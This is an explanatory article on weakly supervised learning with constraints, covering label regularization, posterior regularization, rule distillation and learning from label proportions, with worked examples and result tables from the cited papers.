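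Wang and Manning used this method to train taggers that find names in Chinese and German. They ran an English tagger on sentences that had translations, and used its probabilities for each English word as targets for the matching foreign word. Without any labelled Chinese or German, the taggers reached F1 scores of 64% in Chinese and 60% in German. Ordinary training needed 12,000 labelled Chinese sentences and 1,500 labelled German ones to do as well. But a separate target for every word is close to an uncertain label, so these results are weak evidence about targets that cover a whole collection.

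### Accuracy in the experiments of 2008 and 2010

Label regularization helped most with very few labels. The table gives accuracy in percent from Mann and McCallum's 2010 experiments, which used accurate class shares as targets. SecStr is a two-class task about the local structure of proteins.

| Task and number of labelled examples | Labels only | With entropy regularization | With label regularization |
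|---|---|---|---|
| SecStr, 2 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| SecStr, 100 | 56.7 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| SecStr, 1,000 | 65.4 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| Apartments, 5 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 56.2 |
| Apartments, 50 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| Citations, 5 | 52.4 | 27.0 | 54.7 |
| Citations, 50 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| Citations, 100 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 |

On SecStr, training with two labels and the class shares was slightly more accurate than training with 100 labels alone, though 57% accuracy is still poor for a task with two classes. The gain from adding class shares was gone with 1,000 labels on SecStr and had nearly disappeared with 50 on citations. Entropy regularization was less predictable, and it cut accuracy almost in half when training used five labelled citations.

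Label regularization also beat the other methods on three large language tasks, whatever the number of labels. On messages about cars and aviation, a simpler classifier, naive Bayes trained with expectation maximization (EM), did better with more than one label per class. Adding entropy regularization helped label regularization on this task, and on SecStr the combination reached 66.3%, matching the best supervised method in the comparison.

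Anyone who knows the class shares could also train an ordinary classifier and then shift its thresholds until its predictions match them. Mann and McCallum argue that their method does more than this, because naive Bayes usually gained less when given the same shares. This comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect well, since naive Bayes is a different model and was trained differently. The test that froze the weights of unlabelled words is better evidence, but it concerns constraints on words rather than on overall shares.

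Constraints on words also worked well for the apartment advertisements. In their 2008 experiments, Mann and McCallum trained a CRF using 33 words, each attached to one field with a target of 0.99, and no labelled advertisements, although the researchers who had chosen the words used statistics from labelled data to do it. The CRF labelled 66.9% of the words in the advertisements correctly, against 53.7% for an earlier method that used the same 33 words. When both models also had information about which words occur in similar contexts, the earlier method did better, with 71.5% against the CRF's 68.3%. Adding the 33 words raised the CRF's accuracy from 64.6% to 72.6% with ten labelled advertisements, and from 79.4% to 80.1% with 100.

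### Class-balance terms in deep learning

Neural networks have replaced the models in these experiments, but penalizing a wrong average is still used, often under the name "diversity loss" or as half of an "information maximization" loss.

This penalty is common in domain adaptation, where a network trained on one kind of data must work on another that has no labels, such as images from a different camera. Training encourages confident predictions on the new data, which can make the network collapse and put nearly everything in a few classes. The usual information maximization loss is the average entropy of the individual predictions minus the entropy of the average prediction. Lowering it makes each prediction more certain while spreading the predictions over the classes. *CPDA* (2026) includes this loss as an option for time series, and *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization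 for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) uses it for images. *Safeguarding Mutual Correction in Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Cut Statistics* (2026) adds only the entropy of the average prediction, to keep two networks that learn from each other from collapsing.

Raising the entropy of the average prediction is label regularization with equal shares for all classes. *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* (2026) makes this connection explicit with the loss KL(q‖b), where q is the average prediction over a batch (the small group of inputs a network processes in one training step) and b can be any target distribution. If b is uniform, this reduces to the usual diversity loss. Mann and McCallum used KL(b‖q), which becomes infinite when a class disappears from the predictions. KL(q‖b) stays finite, and with ten equally common classes it is at most ln 10, or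 about 2.3, even if the network puts every input in one class.

Equal shares are a convenient target because they require no measurement, but they can be badly wrong. If 5% of a hospital's scans show a disease, a uniform target pushes the network to predict the disease in half of them. Equal shares make more sense when the network creates the classes itself. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) uses the entropy of the average assignment to stop a network that groups unlabelled data from putting everything into one group.

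Mann and McCallum averaged over the whole unlabelled set, but a batch of 64 images can't cover 1,000 classes, so its average will differ from the target even if every prediction is correct. *CAMA* (2026), a method for adapting models that link images and text while they are in use, reduces the weight of the KL term for this reason. With B inputs and K classes, it keeps B / (B + K − 1) of the weight, which is 88% for 64 images and 10 classes but only 6% for 64 images and 1,000 classes. The weight still has to be chosen carefully, because too little allows collapse and too much prevents the model from adapting. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which deals with medical images, instead keeps a running estimate of how often the network predicts each class and uses it to weight the training loss. Each new batch contributes 10% to the estimate.

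*Exploiting Radio Frequency Fingerprints for Device Identification* (2025) addresses when such a term should improve individual predictions. The task is to recognize radio devices from their signals after the receiver changes. Training uses provisional labels for the new signals and constrains the predictions so that each device's overall share matches a known value or one estimated from those labels. The paper proves that the adapted model will be more accurate than the original model if the provisional labels are also more accurate than the original model and any estimated shares are close to the true ones.

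## Projecting predictions onto the constraints during training

Posterior regularization (PR) also trains a model on provisional labels. It takes the model's current predictions, changes them as little as possible so that they satisfy the constraints, and refits the model to the changed predictions. Training with generalized expectation criteria (GE) has no such intermediate step.

### The objective and the two steps

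Ganchev and colleagues maximize

J(θ) = L(θ) − the smallest KL(q‖p) over all q in Q

Here θ is the model's parameters and p is its posterior, the distribution over all possible labellings of the unlabelled data. Q is the set of distributions that satisfy the constraints. L(θ) is the log-likelihood of the data, minus any penalty on the parameters. For a hidden Markov model (HMM), it includes the log probability of the observed sentences, where the probability is summed over every possible tagging. A tagger can therefore score badly by assigning the sentences low probability or by having a posterior far from Q.

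Logistic regression and conditional random fields don't model their inputs, so for them L contains only the labelled examples and the parameter penalty. Without labelled examples or a penalty, every model whose posterior lies in Q gets J = 0, the highest possible value. PR then has the same problem as GE, since many different models score equally well.

Training alternates between two steps.

1. Projection: keep θ fixed and find the q in Q with the smallest KL(q‖p).
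2. Refitting: keep q fixed and find the θ that maximizes the average of log p(X, Y), where X is the data and q supplies the probabilities of the labellings Y.

Without constraints, the projection would set q equal to p, and the procedure would be ordinary expectation maximization (EM). PR does not change EM's refitting step. For an HMM, that step sets the new parameters to ratios of fractional counts. If q gives a word a 0.433 chance of being a verb, the program counts 0.433 of a verb.

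We can see why J never falls by defining F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q‖p). J(θ) is the highest value F can reach with a q from Q, and the projection finds that q, so F equals J after each projection. Refitting can't lower F, because F is the average that refitting maximizes plus the entropy of q, which doesn't depend on θ. The next projection can't lower F either, because the old q is still in Q. F then equals J at the new parameters, so J is at least as high as before. Training can still stop at a local maximum of J.

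### One unknown number per constraint

A 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags per word has about 4 × 10²⁴ taggings, and q has to give each of them a probability. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for optimizing under constraints, make this manageable. Write the constraint as E[φ] ≤ b, with the average taken under q. It gets a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one gets a multiplier γ. Setting the derivative with respect to q(Y) to zero gives

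log q(Y) + 1 − log p(Y) + λφ(Y) + γ = 0

and therefore

q(Y) = p(Y) · exp(−λφ(Y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. All 4 × 10²⁴ values now depend on the single number λ. A second constraint, such as "at least one noun", adds a second multiplier and a second term in the exponent.

The program finds λ by solving the dual problem, which is to maximize −λb − log Z(λ). This function is concave with slope E[φ] − b, so λ rises while the average E[φ] is above its limit b. If the model already satisfies the constraint, λ stays at zero and q equals p.

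### A sentence of two words

Suppose a tagger gives two words verb probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, independently of each other. The expected number of verbs is 0.5, but the constraint requires at least 1. In the notation above, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1, so each verb in a tagging multiplies the tagging's probability by exp(λ), before normalization. This multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by exp(λ).

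The odds start at 0.25 and 0.429. The two new probabilities must add up to 1, which happens when the product of the new odds is 1. The factor is therefore 1/√(0.25 × 0.429), or about 3.06, and λ is about 1.12. The new probabilities are 0.433 and 0.567. The table compares this projection with a hard rule that removes the verbless tagging and rescales the rest.

| Tagging | Model p | Projection q | Hard rule |
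|---|---|---|---|
| No verb | 0.560 | 0.246 | 0 |
| Only the first word | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.318 |
| Only the second word | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.545 |
| Both words | 0.060 | 0.246 | 0.136 |
| Expected number of verbs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| KL divergence from p | 0 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

The projection satisfies the constraint exactly, but it still puts about 25% of the probability on the tagging without a verb. It puts an equal share on the tagging with two verbs, which offsets this in the average. The distribution under the hard rule also satisfies the constraint, but it is almost three times as far from p, so PR doesn't use it.

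The constraint also doesn't contain any information about which word is the verb. The original tagger would mark neither word as a verb, since both probabilities are below one half. After the projection, it would mark the second word. If the first word is the actual verb, the tagger would then make two mistakes instead of one.

The projection also changes confident predictions very little. The same factor would raise a word's verb probability from 0.001 to about 0.003 and leave a probability of zero unchanged. If the model is confidently wrong about the only verb in a sentence, PR will mostly raise the verb probabilities of other words.

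### When the projection is easy to compute

In the example, the two words remain independent after the projection because the number of verbs is a sum with one term per word. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the program can multiply each word's verb score by exp(λ) separately. The program can do the same in an HMM, where the forward-backward algorithm can then compute the new probabilities as usual. But the algorithm has to run again for every value of λ the program tries.

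If each constraint applies within a single sentence, the program can project each sentence's predictions separately. Constraints on a whole collection link the sentences through shared multipliers, so the program has to process them together.

Some projections have a simple formula. Ganchev and colleagues train two classifiers on different parts of the input, such as a name and the words around it, and require them to agree on unlabelled data. The projected probability of each label is proportional to the square root of the product of the two classifiers' probabilities for it. With two possible labels, if one classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the provisional label for both is "person" with probability 0.75.

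They tested this kind of agreement constraint on finding noun phrases. It raised the F1 score from 73.2% to 78.2% with 10 labelled sentences, but lowered it from 91.3% to 90.6% with 500. Two classifiers can agree on a wrong answer, and the constraint could add little once there were enough labels.

### Predicting with the model or with the projection

After training, one can use the model's own predictions p or project them onto the constraints again and use the result, q. On new data, p may violate the constraints, while q satisfies them by construction. Ganchev and colleagues found that projecting before prediction usually helps if the constraints make sense for the new data.

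Sometimes the information a constraint needs isn't available for new sentences. In one experiment, they trained parsers, which find the grammatical links between words, for Bulgarian and Spanish from sentences with English translations. The constraint required the parser to keep at least 90% of the links carried over from English, in expectation. New sentences came without translations, so the parsers had to predict with p. With 10,000 training sentences, their best parsers linked 67.8% of Bulgarian words and 70.6% of Spanish words correctly.

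The averages of the projected predictions q match the targets even if the model has learned nothing, so they can't be used to check whether training worked. The averages of the model's own predictions p can be used for this, and so can KL(q‖p), which measures how much the projection still has to change p. Neither measures whether the individual predictions are correct.

### Word alignment

In word alignment, ordinary EM training links rare words to too many words in the other language. A rare word occurs in few sentences, so the model can give each of its links a high probability without making other sentences less likely.

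Ganchev and colleagues trained an HMM on 100,000 English-French sentence pairs from the Hansard corpus of Canadian parliamentary proceedings. One set of constraints required each source word to have at most one link in expectation. Enforcing this as a hard rule in the HMM would require adding up the probabilities of all one-to-one alignments, which nobody knows how to do efficiently, whereas the expected number of links is a simple sum.

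Another set of constraints applied to two models, one for each translation direction, and required them to agree on the probability of every possible link. Both sets improved the alignments. With the limit of one link, the average entropy of a word's translations fell from 2.0–2.6 bits (equivalent to four to six equally likely translations) to 0.6 bits (about one and a half).

Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010), in *Learning Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, give fuller results for six language pairs, each in both directions. They adjusted the HMMs to find about the same share of the correct links as IBM Model 4, a more complex standard model. They then compared precision, the share of predicted links that were correct. The limit of one link raised the HMM's precision by an average of 11% in relative terms, and agreement between directions raised it by 14%. The constrained models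 beat IBM Model 4 in nine of the twelve cases. The gains rose to 20–30% with little training data, and precision for rare words rose by up to 50 percentage points.

The constraints also caused errors where the correct alignment was not one-to-one. For English and French, the limit raised the share of one-to-one links from 78% to 97.3%, close to the 98.1% in alignments made by people. For English and Portuguese, it raised the share from 84.7% to 95.8%, above the human figure of 90.8%. In one French example, the English word "met" corresponds to the two words "est ouverte". The ordinary HMM linked "met" to both words and, wrongly, to a third. The constraints removed the wrong link but also lost the correct alignment.

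Accurate projections took much more computing time. Graça and colleagues trained the models with the agreement constraint on 10,000 English-French sentence pairs in 14 minutes when they stopped each projection early. Projecting accurately took 4 hours and 14 minutes, but it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 70% to 85%. (Recall is the share of correct links that the model finds.) Graça and colleagues suggested faster optimization methods that would probably reduce the time.

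Predicting with q gave a small, consistent improvement over predicting with p. But Ganchev and colleagues found that applying the limit only at prediction time worked less well than applying it only during training. The model had learned from the projected alignments, although none of its parameters directly controls how many links a word has.

### Part-of-speech induction

The other experiment used an HMM to discover parts of speech without labels. Most words have only one or two possible tags. For example, "run" can be a noun or a verb, but never an adjective. EM training, however, gives most words a small probability for nearly every tag.

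To discourage this, Ganchev and colleagues measured how many different tags each word receives. For each tag, they took its highest probability across all occurrences of the word, then added these maxima. The sum is 1 if every occurrence of "run" is certainly a noun, and 2 if some are certainly nouns and others certainly verbs. The training objective subtracts σ times this sum for each word, which penalizes each new tag for a word but not further uses of the same tag.

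This constraint requires no target value, but it does require a suitable σ. A very large σ would force every occurrence of a word to have the same tag probabilities, so "run" could not be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

*Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models* (Graça, Ganchev and colleagues, 2009) reports the exact figures for the same three collections of text. For words that occur more than ten times, the average sum was 1.14 in Portuguese, 1.04 in Bulgarian and 1.23 in English when the HMM learned from correct tags. After EM training without labels, the averages were 4.57, 3.51 and 3.97.

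The model's hidden states have no names, so they must be matched to real tags before accuracy can be measured. One method gives each state the tag it most often coincides with, so several states can share a tag. A stricter method uses each tag only once. The table gives percent accuracy, first with shared tags and then under the stricter method. The Bayesian method is a standard alternative that favors tags that each produce few words. The PR results use σ = 32.

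| Training method | Portuguese | Bulgarian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 64.0 / 40.4 | 59.4 / 42.0 | 67.5 / 46.4 |
| Bayesian prior | 60.4 / 51.1 | 54.9 / 46.4 | 68.2 / 52.8 |
| PR | 69.2 / 43.2 | 66.0 / 48.7 | 70.2 / 49.5 |

PR beat EM on both measures in all three languages. The Bayesian method did better than PR on the stricter measure in Portuguese and English, partly because PR spread the nouns over about four states, and only one of them could count as correct.

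The Bayesian method often reached the lowest number of tags per word, but its states were less informative about the true tags than EM's. So a model can score better on the desired average property and still be less informative about individual words. The researchers could see PR's advantage here only because they had correct tags to compare with.

*Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) also applied PR to grammar, using a similar penalty to limit which parts of speech can depend on each other. Accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than with EM on average across 12 languages, and at least one point higher in nine of them.

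### Approximations of one Bayesian problem

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning from Measurements in Exponential Families*, treat labels and constraints alike as measurements of the unknown labelling. Suppose that the true value of the constraint feature is φ(X, Y) and that a noisy report gives b. The best parameters then maximize

L(θ) + log E[P(b | φ(X, Y))]

where the average is over the model's labellings Y, and P(b | φ) is the probability of reporting b when the true value is φ. This is usually intractable, because the probability of the report depends on the labels of the entire data set together. Ganchev and colleagues show how several methods approximate it.

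- GE moves the average inside and uses P(b | E[φ]). If the noise follows a normal distribution, the penalty is the squared gap between the model's average and the target.
- PR introduces q, uses P(b | E[φ]) with the average taken under q, and subtracts KL(q‖p).
- Constraint-driven learning, which Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) introduced in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, restricts q to a single labelling. The program looks for one labelling that is probable and satisfies the constraints well, then trains on it as if it were correct.

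The table shows the difference for the 100 e-mails, exactly 30 of which are spam. It gives each method's penalty for a filter that gives every message a 0.3 chance of being spam and for one that is certain about 30 messages.

| Method | What has to match the target | Every message at 0.3 | Certain about 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The count in each possible labelling | 2.4 | 0 |
| GE | The model's expected count | 0 | 0 |
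| PR | The expected count under q | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint-driven learning | The count in one labelling | 61 | 0 |

If each label is drawn at random, the flat filter has only a 9% chance of producing exactly 30 spam messages, and −ln 0.09 is about 2.4. GE and PR do not penalize this uncertainty because the filter's expected count is already right. Constraint-driven learning penalizes the filter heavily, but nothing favors any particular 30 messages, so it would pick 30 arbitrarily and train the filter to be certain about them. All four penalties are zero for a filter that is certain about the wrong 30 messages, so even the exact Bayesian calculation would not reveal that error without further information.

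Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2012, first appeared in 2009), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, started from GE and arrived at the same objective as PR with a penalty on slack. GE's gradient takes a lot of computation, so they avoided it by introducing a separate distribution q that stays close to the model. Training alternates between finding the q closest to the model and finding the model closest to q, and they call these steps alternating projections. Their method was about as accurate as GE with minimal supervision and took less computation. With constraints on structure and some labelled data, it did 3–6% better than constraint-driven learning.

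These results suggest that replacing GE with PR loses little accuracy, at least on the tasks tested. Ganchev and colleagues did not determine how much accuracy each approximation loses in general.

### Choosing between PR and GE

The main argument for PR in 2010 was that it took less computing time than GE. For structured models, the gradient of GE is slow to compute because it includes a covariance. PR avoids this covariance because its projection step uses only the constraint features and its refitting step uses only the model's features. Ganchev and colleagues considered GE far too slow when there were many constraints.

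This argument is weaker now, because Gregory Druck's shortcut greatly reduces the computation GE needs for label sequences. PR may need many runs of the forward-backward algorithm for each projection, as in the four-hour alignment experiment.

PR is still a natural choice for models with hidden variables that are already trained with EM, because it changes only one of EM's two steps. It also suits constraints that apply to each sentence separately and remain available at prediction time, when q can correct the model's output.

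When the constraint is a single overall class share and there are no labelled examples, PR only shifts the filter's threshold, which is a serious weakness. If the filter's spam probabilities add up to 42 and the target is 30, the projection multiplies the odds of every message by the same factor, which leaves the messages' ranking by spam probability unchanged. A logistic regression can match the new probabilities exactly by lowering its intercept. GE also changes the weights of individual words, so it can change the ranking, though not necessarily for the better.

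### Rules for neural networks

*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, by Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), brought the projection into deep learning. One of its rules, for film and product reviews, is that a whole sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin, but the acting is superb", should have the same sentiment as the part after "but".

Each rule gives a possible label a truth value r between 0 and 1, and the constraint asks for an average truth value of 1. The projection is

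q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−C(1 − r))

Hu and colleagues set C, the penalty weight on slack, to 6 in advance. C is also the highest value the multiplier can take. An average truth value of 1 is normally out of reach, so the multiplier goes to that maximum and the program doesn't need to search for it.

Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.3 chance of being positive and the part after "but" a 0.9 chance. In the rule's formula, "positive" has a truth value of 0.95 and "negative" has 0.55. The projection multiplies the odds of "positive" by exp(6 × 0.4), or about 11, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.83.

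The network then learns from a mixture of the true labels and the projected predictions, and the program recomputes the projection for every batch. Hu and colleagues call this rule distillation, with q as the "teacher" and the network as the "student". The network's early predictions are poor, so it learns mainly from the true labels at first, and the weight of the projected predictions increases over time. Unlike most uses of PR, rule distillation worked best when both parts of the loss used the same labelled data.

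Hu and colleagues reported results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Training with the constraints raised the accuracy of the network's own predictions from 87.2% to 88.8%, and the projected predictions, q, reached 89.3%. Projecting the predictions of a network trained without the constraints gave only 87.9%, so most of the gain seemed to come from using the constraints during training.

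This turned out to be wrong. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) repeated the experiment from 100 random starting points because accuracy varied by several percentage points between them. The table gives the average accuracy over these runs, in percent.

| Use of the rule | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
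| None | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| In training only | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| At prediction only | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Both | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Nearly all of the gain came from applying the rule at prediction time. The network had hardly learned the rule from its provisional labels. The KL divergence between q and p also suggests this, since on "A but B" sentences it was 0.27 for an ordinary network and 0.26 after distillation. The word-alignment model did learn from projected predictions, so whether this step works depends on the model and the constraint.

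Better word representations helped more than the rule did. Krishna and colleagues gave the network ELMo embeddings, which represent each word in context and come from a language model trained on a large amount of text. In a comparison using only sentence labels, the embeddings raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences from 78.7% to 86.5% without the rule and lowered the KL divergence to 0.13. Adding the rule at prediction time then raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

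Krishna and colleagues also asked nine people to judge each of these sentences. When they kept only sentences on which people largely agreed, projection lowered average accuracy. The rule had helped mainly with ambiguous sentences, and the higher overall average had hidden the drop in accuracy on clear ones.

Researchers have continued to use such rules. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) lists rule distillation as one of several ways to add logic to a network's training. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) applies the same "but" rule when the training labels come from unreliable annotators.

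The formula for q is also common in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to obtain high rewards. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) describes objectives with a KL penalty as standard in that field. When a system must earn a high average reward while staying close to its original behaviour p, the best solution is proportional to p · exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The reward takes the place of −φ, and 1/β takes the place of λ. In reinforcement learning, people usually choose β in advance and accept whatever average reward results, whereas PR with strict constraints fixes the average and solves for λ.

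## Training from the label proportions of groups

With one overall class share and no labelled examples, posterior regularization can only shift a filter's threshold. Learning from label proportions (LLP) uses more information, because the share of each class is known for each group of instances, called a bag.

When groups have different label proportions, a model can't match them all by making the same prediction for every example. Suppose that one mailbox is 80% spam and another of the same size is 20% spam. A filter that gives every message a 0.5 chance of being spam matches the overall proportion of spam, but not the proportion in either mailbox. To match both, the filter has to use something that differs between the mailboxes, such as a word that is more common in the first.

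Elections routinely produce this kind of data. In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) give the example of New York, where 62.6% voted for Barack Obama in 2012. By a standard bound that they use, the share in a random sample of at least 738 voters will be within 5 percentage points of the official result with 95% probability.

Medical samples also come in natural bags. A blood test can measure the share of each type among a patient's white cells, even if nobody has labelled images of the individual cells. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLP on images of blood cells grouped by patient. LLP is also used on tissue images in pathology, because labelling every region by hand is expensive.

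### Recovering class averages from bag averages

The method of Quadrianto and colleagues, called the mean map, trains a logistic regression without ever assigning a label to a message. This is possible because the labels enter the log loss in a very simple way. Let y be 1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message, and let s be the filter's score, the sum of its word weights times the word counts. The log loss for one message is

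ln(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)) − y · s/2

Only the last term contains the label. Over a whole collection, training therefore needs just one number per word that depends on the labels, the average of y times the word's count. Patrini (2015), in *Learning from Aggregates*, calls the list of these averages the mean operator. For the word "free", the average equals

(share of spam × average count in spam) − (share of legitimate mail × average count in legitimate mail)

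The mean map finds the two class averages by solving linear equations. Suppose that "free" occurs in 50% of the messages in mailbox A, which is 80% spam, and in 20% of those in mailbox B, which is 20% spam. Count each word at most once per message, and write u for the frequency of "free" in spam and v for its frequency in legitimate mail. Then

0.8u + 0.2v = 0.50

0.2u + 0.8v = 0.20

The solution is u = 0.60 and v = 0.10. To train on the messages in mailbox B, the program needs the value 0.2 · 0.60 − 0.8 · 0.10 = 0.04. It repeats the calculation for every word, then trains an ordinary logistic regression with these estimates in place of averages computed from labels. The training step is a convex problem, so it doesn't have the separate peaks that make generalized expectation criteria depend on the starting point.

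The class averages can also help estimate a mailbox's unknown spam share. If "free" occurs in 60% of spam, 10% of other messages and 25% of the mailbox's messages, the share is probably about (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 30%. Quadrianto and colleagues estimate unknown shares this way, but use all the features at once.

The equations assume that u and v are the same in both mailboxes. In other words, once we know whether a message is spam, knowing which mailbox it came from should tell us nothing more about its content. Without this assumption, each mailbox would have its own pair of class averages, leaving two unknowns for every equation, as Patrini points out. The assumption fails if mailbox A belongs to a Spanish speaker and mailbox B to an English speaker. Spanish words would be far more common in A, and the mean map would treat them as signs of spam.

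The bags must also differ in their shares. If both mailboxes were 50% spam, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and we couldn't solve for u and v separately. If the shares are close, small chance errors can change the solution a lot. With shares of 55% and 50%, "free" should occur in 37.5% and 35% of the messages, but in a mailbox of 600 messages, a chance error of 2 percentage points is normal. If the first figure comes out at 39.5%, the solution becomes u = 0.80 and v = −0.10, which is impossible for a frequency. With the original shares of 80% and 20%, the same error changes u only to 0.63 and v to 0.09.

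With more classes, there must be at least as many bags as classes, and each class's share must vary in its own way from bag to bag. If every bag held equal numbers of baseball and hockey messages, adding more bags would not help a model tell the two apart.

Quadrianto and colleagues observed the effect of similar bags on a three-class data set of DNA sequences. When one bag contained only the first class, another only the second, and the third bag a mixture of all three classes, the mean map misclassified 14.8% of the test instances. When all three bags were mixtures, it misclassified 31.3%. Always guessing the most common class gives an error of 41.6%. With more bags than classes, the program can reduce the error further by giving more weight to larger and more informative bags. On one two-class task with eight bags, this weighting reduced the error from 33.4% to 21.1%.

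### Matching the share in every bag

The mean map assumes that class averages are equal across bags, which is probably not true of voters. For example, the purple party's supporters may be younger in a city than in the countryside. Proportion matching doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't use class averages. It trains a classifier so that its predicted share in each bag is as close as possible to the known share. Yu and colleagues analysed this approach as "empirical proportion risk minimization", and *Co-training for Demographic Classification Using Deep Learning from Label Proportions* (Ardehaly and Culotta, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The training loop has five steps.

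1. The program picks a few bags and loads all of their instances. If it processes 1,024 images at a time, it can load 64 bags of 16 or 8 bags of 128.
2. The network predicts class probabilities for every image.
3. The program averages these predictions within each bag.
4. It computes a loss for each bag. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which multiplies each class's known share by the logarithm of its average prediction, adds up the results and changes the sign.
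5. It adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the total loss, then continues with other bags.

The cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so proportion matching is label regularization applied to each bag separately. Each training step uses complete bags, so the average prediction covers exactly the instances that the known label proportion describes. After training, the network classifies single images without needing bags.

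Within a bag, the loss pushes every uncertain prediction in the same direction. The network can learn to separate instances only because different bags push in different directions. In the example of the two mailboxes, a logistic regression whose weights all start at zero gives every message a spam probability of 0.5. By the gradient formula for label regularization, the weight of "free" gets an upward push of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from mailbox A and a downward push of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from mailbox B, so it rises. A word that occurs in every message gets equal pushes up and down, so its weight stays at zero.

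The model would also give weight to Spanish words if they occurred mainly in mailbox A. With only two bags, proportion matching can therefore make the same mistake as the mean map. Adding bags corrects the mistake if some of them contain many Spanish messages and little spam.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the results depend on how the data is grouped. They used records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and tried to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. In each test, they grouped the training data by one characteristic and replaced the individual labels with the share of high earners in each group. They trained a support vector machine that searches for individual labels consistent with these shares. The baseline gives each person the more common label in their group.

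| Characteristic that defines the bags | Number of bags | Error (%) | Baseline error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | 41 | 18.8 | 24.0 |
| Education | 16 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Occupation | 15 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Relationship | 5 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Race | 5 | 24.0 | 24.3 |

Five bags based on relationship were as useful as 41 based on native country, but five based on race were almost useless. Yu and colleagues explain that the racial groups had very similar characteristics, which made most of those bags redundant.

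### Using the whole distribution of counts

Proportion matching works less well with large bags. In *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on bags of 128 instances and found that its predictions stayed very uncertain throughout training. This resembles the flat solution of label regularization, but within each bag.

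Using the exact counts can discourage this. In the example of 100 e-mails, the exact Bayesian calculation penalized the flat filter because, under its predictions, the observed count of 30 spam messages had only a 9% chance.

In their moment-matching paper, Ma and colleagues assume that the labels in a bag are independent of each other given the instances. The label counts then follow a Poisson multinomial distribution, the distribution of the totals when each instance draws a label from its own set of probabilities. Ideally, training would choose the network that makes the observed counts most probable. But for m instances and q classes, the best available way to compute this probability takes time that grows as m^(q−1) · log m. With 64 images and ten classes, the first factor alone is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

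One shortcut is to treat each class separately. Each image is either a cat or not, for example, and a fast Fourier transform can compute the probability of every possible number of cats in a bag in time proportional to m · log m. Training then makes the observed number more probable. Ma and colleagues call this proportional value classification. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 76.0% accuracy with random bags of 128, against 49.2% for proportion matching. The advantage seems to depend heavily on how the networks are trained, since the figures were 64.4% and 60.0% in the moment-matching paper, which used a different training set-up.

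Moment matching compares a few summaries of the distribution instead. The first moment is the list of class shares, so matching it alone is proportion matching. The second moment concerns pairs of instances. For classes c and d it is

M(c, d) = mα(c) · (mα(d) − e) / (m(m − 1))

where m is the bag size, α(c) and α(d) are the known shares, and e is 1 if c and d are the same class and 0 otherwise. M(c, d) is the chance that two different instances, drawn at random from the bag, have the labels c and d in that order. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The first instance can be any of the mα(c) members of class c, and the second any of the mα(d) members of class d. If the classes are the same, one member is already taken, so the formula subtracts 1. It is called a factorial moment because it multiplies a count by the next lower number, as a factorial does.

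The network's second moment is its probability of c for the first instance times its probability of d for the second, averaged over the same pairs. Training reduces the difference between this average and M(c, d).

If a bag holds four messages and two are spam, the chance that two different messages drawn from it are both spam is 2 · 1 / (4 · 3), or about 0.167. This is the target for the filter's second moment. A filter that gives every message a 0.5 chance of being spam has the right average, but its second moment is 0.25. A filter that gives two messages a chance of 1 and the other two a chance of 0 matches the target exactly, even if it picks the wrong two.

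The difference is much smaller in large bags. If a filter predicts the known spam share α for every message in a bag of m messages, the difference is α(1 − α)/(m − 1). In a bag of 100 messages with 30% spam, the target is 0.0879 and this filter gets 0.0900.

Moment matching lets the network stay uncertain when the labels are unpredictable. The counts then vary from bag to bag, and so do the targets. Ma and colleagues prove that the network's moments should equal the average of these targets, and that a classifier giving the true probabilities achieves this. They also prove that matching more moments can only narrow the set of best classifiers, but not that the true one is the only one left. Their independence assumption can also fail, for instance when a patient's physiology affects all of that patient's blood cells.

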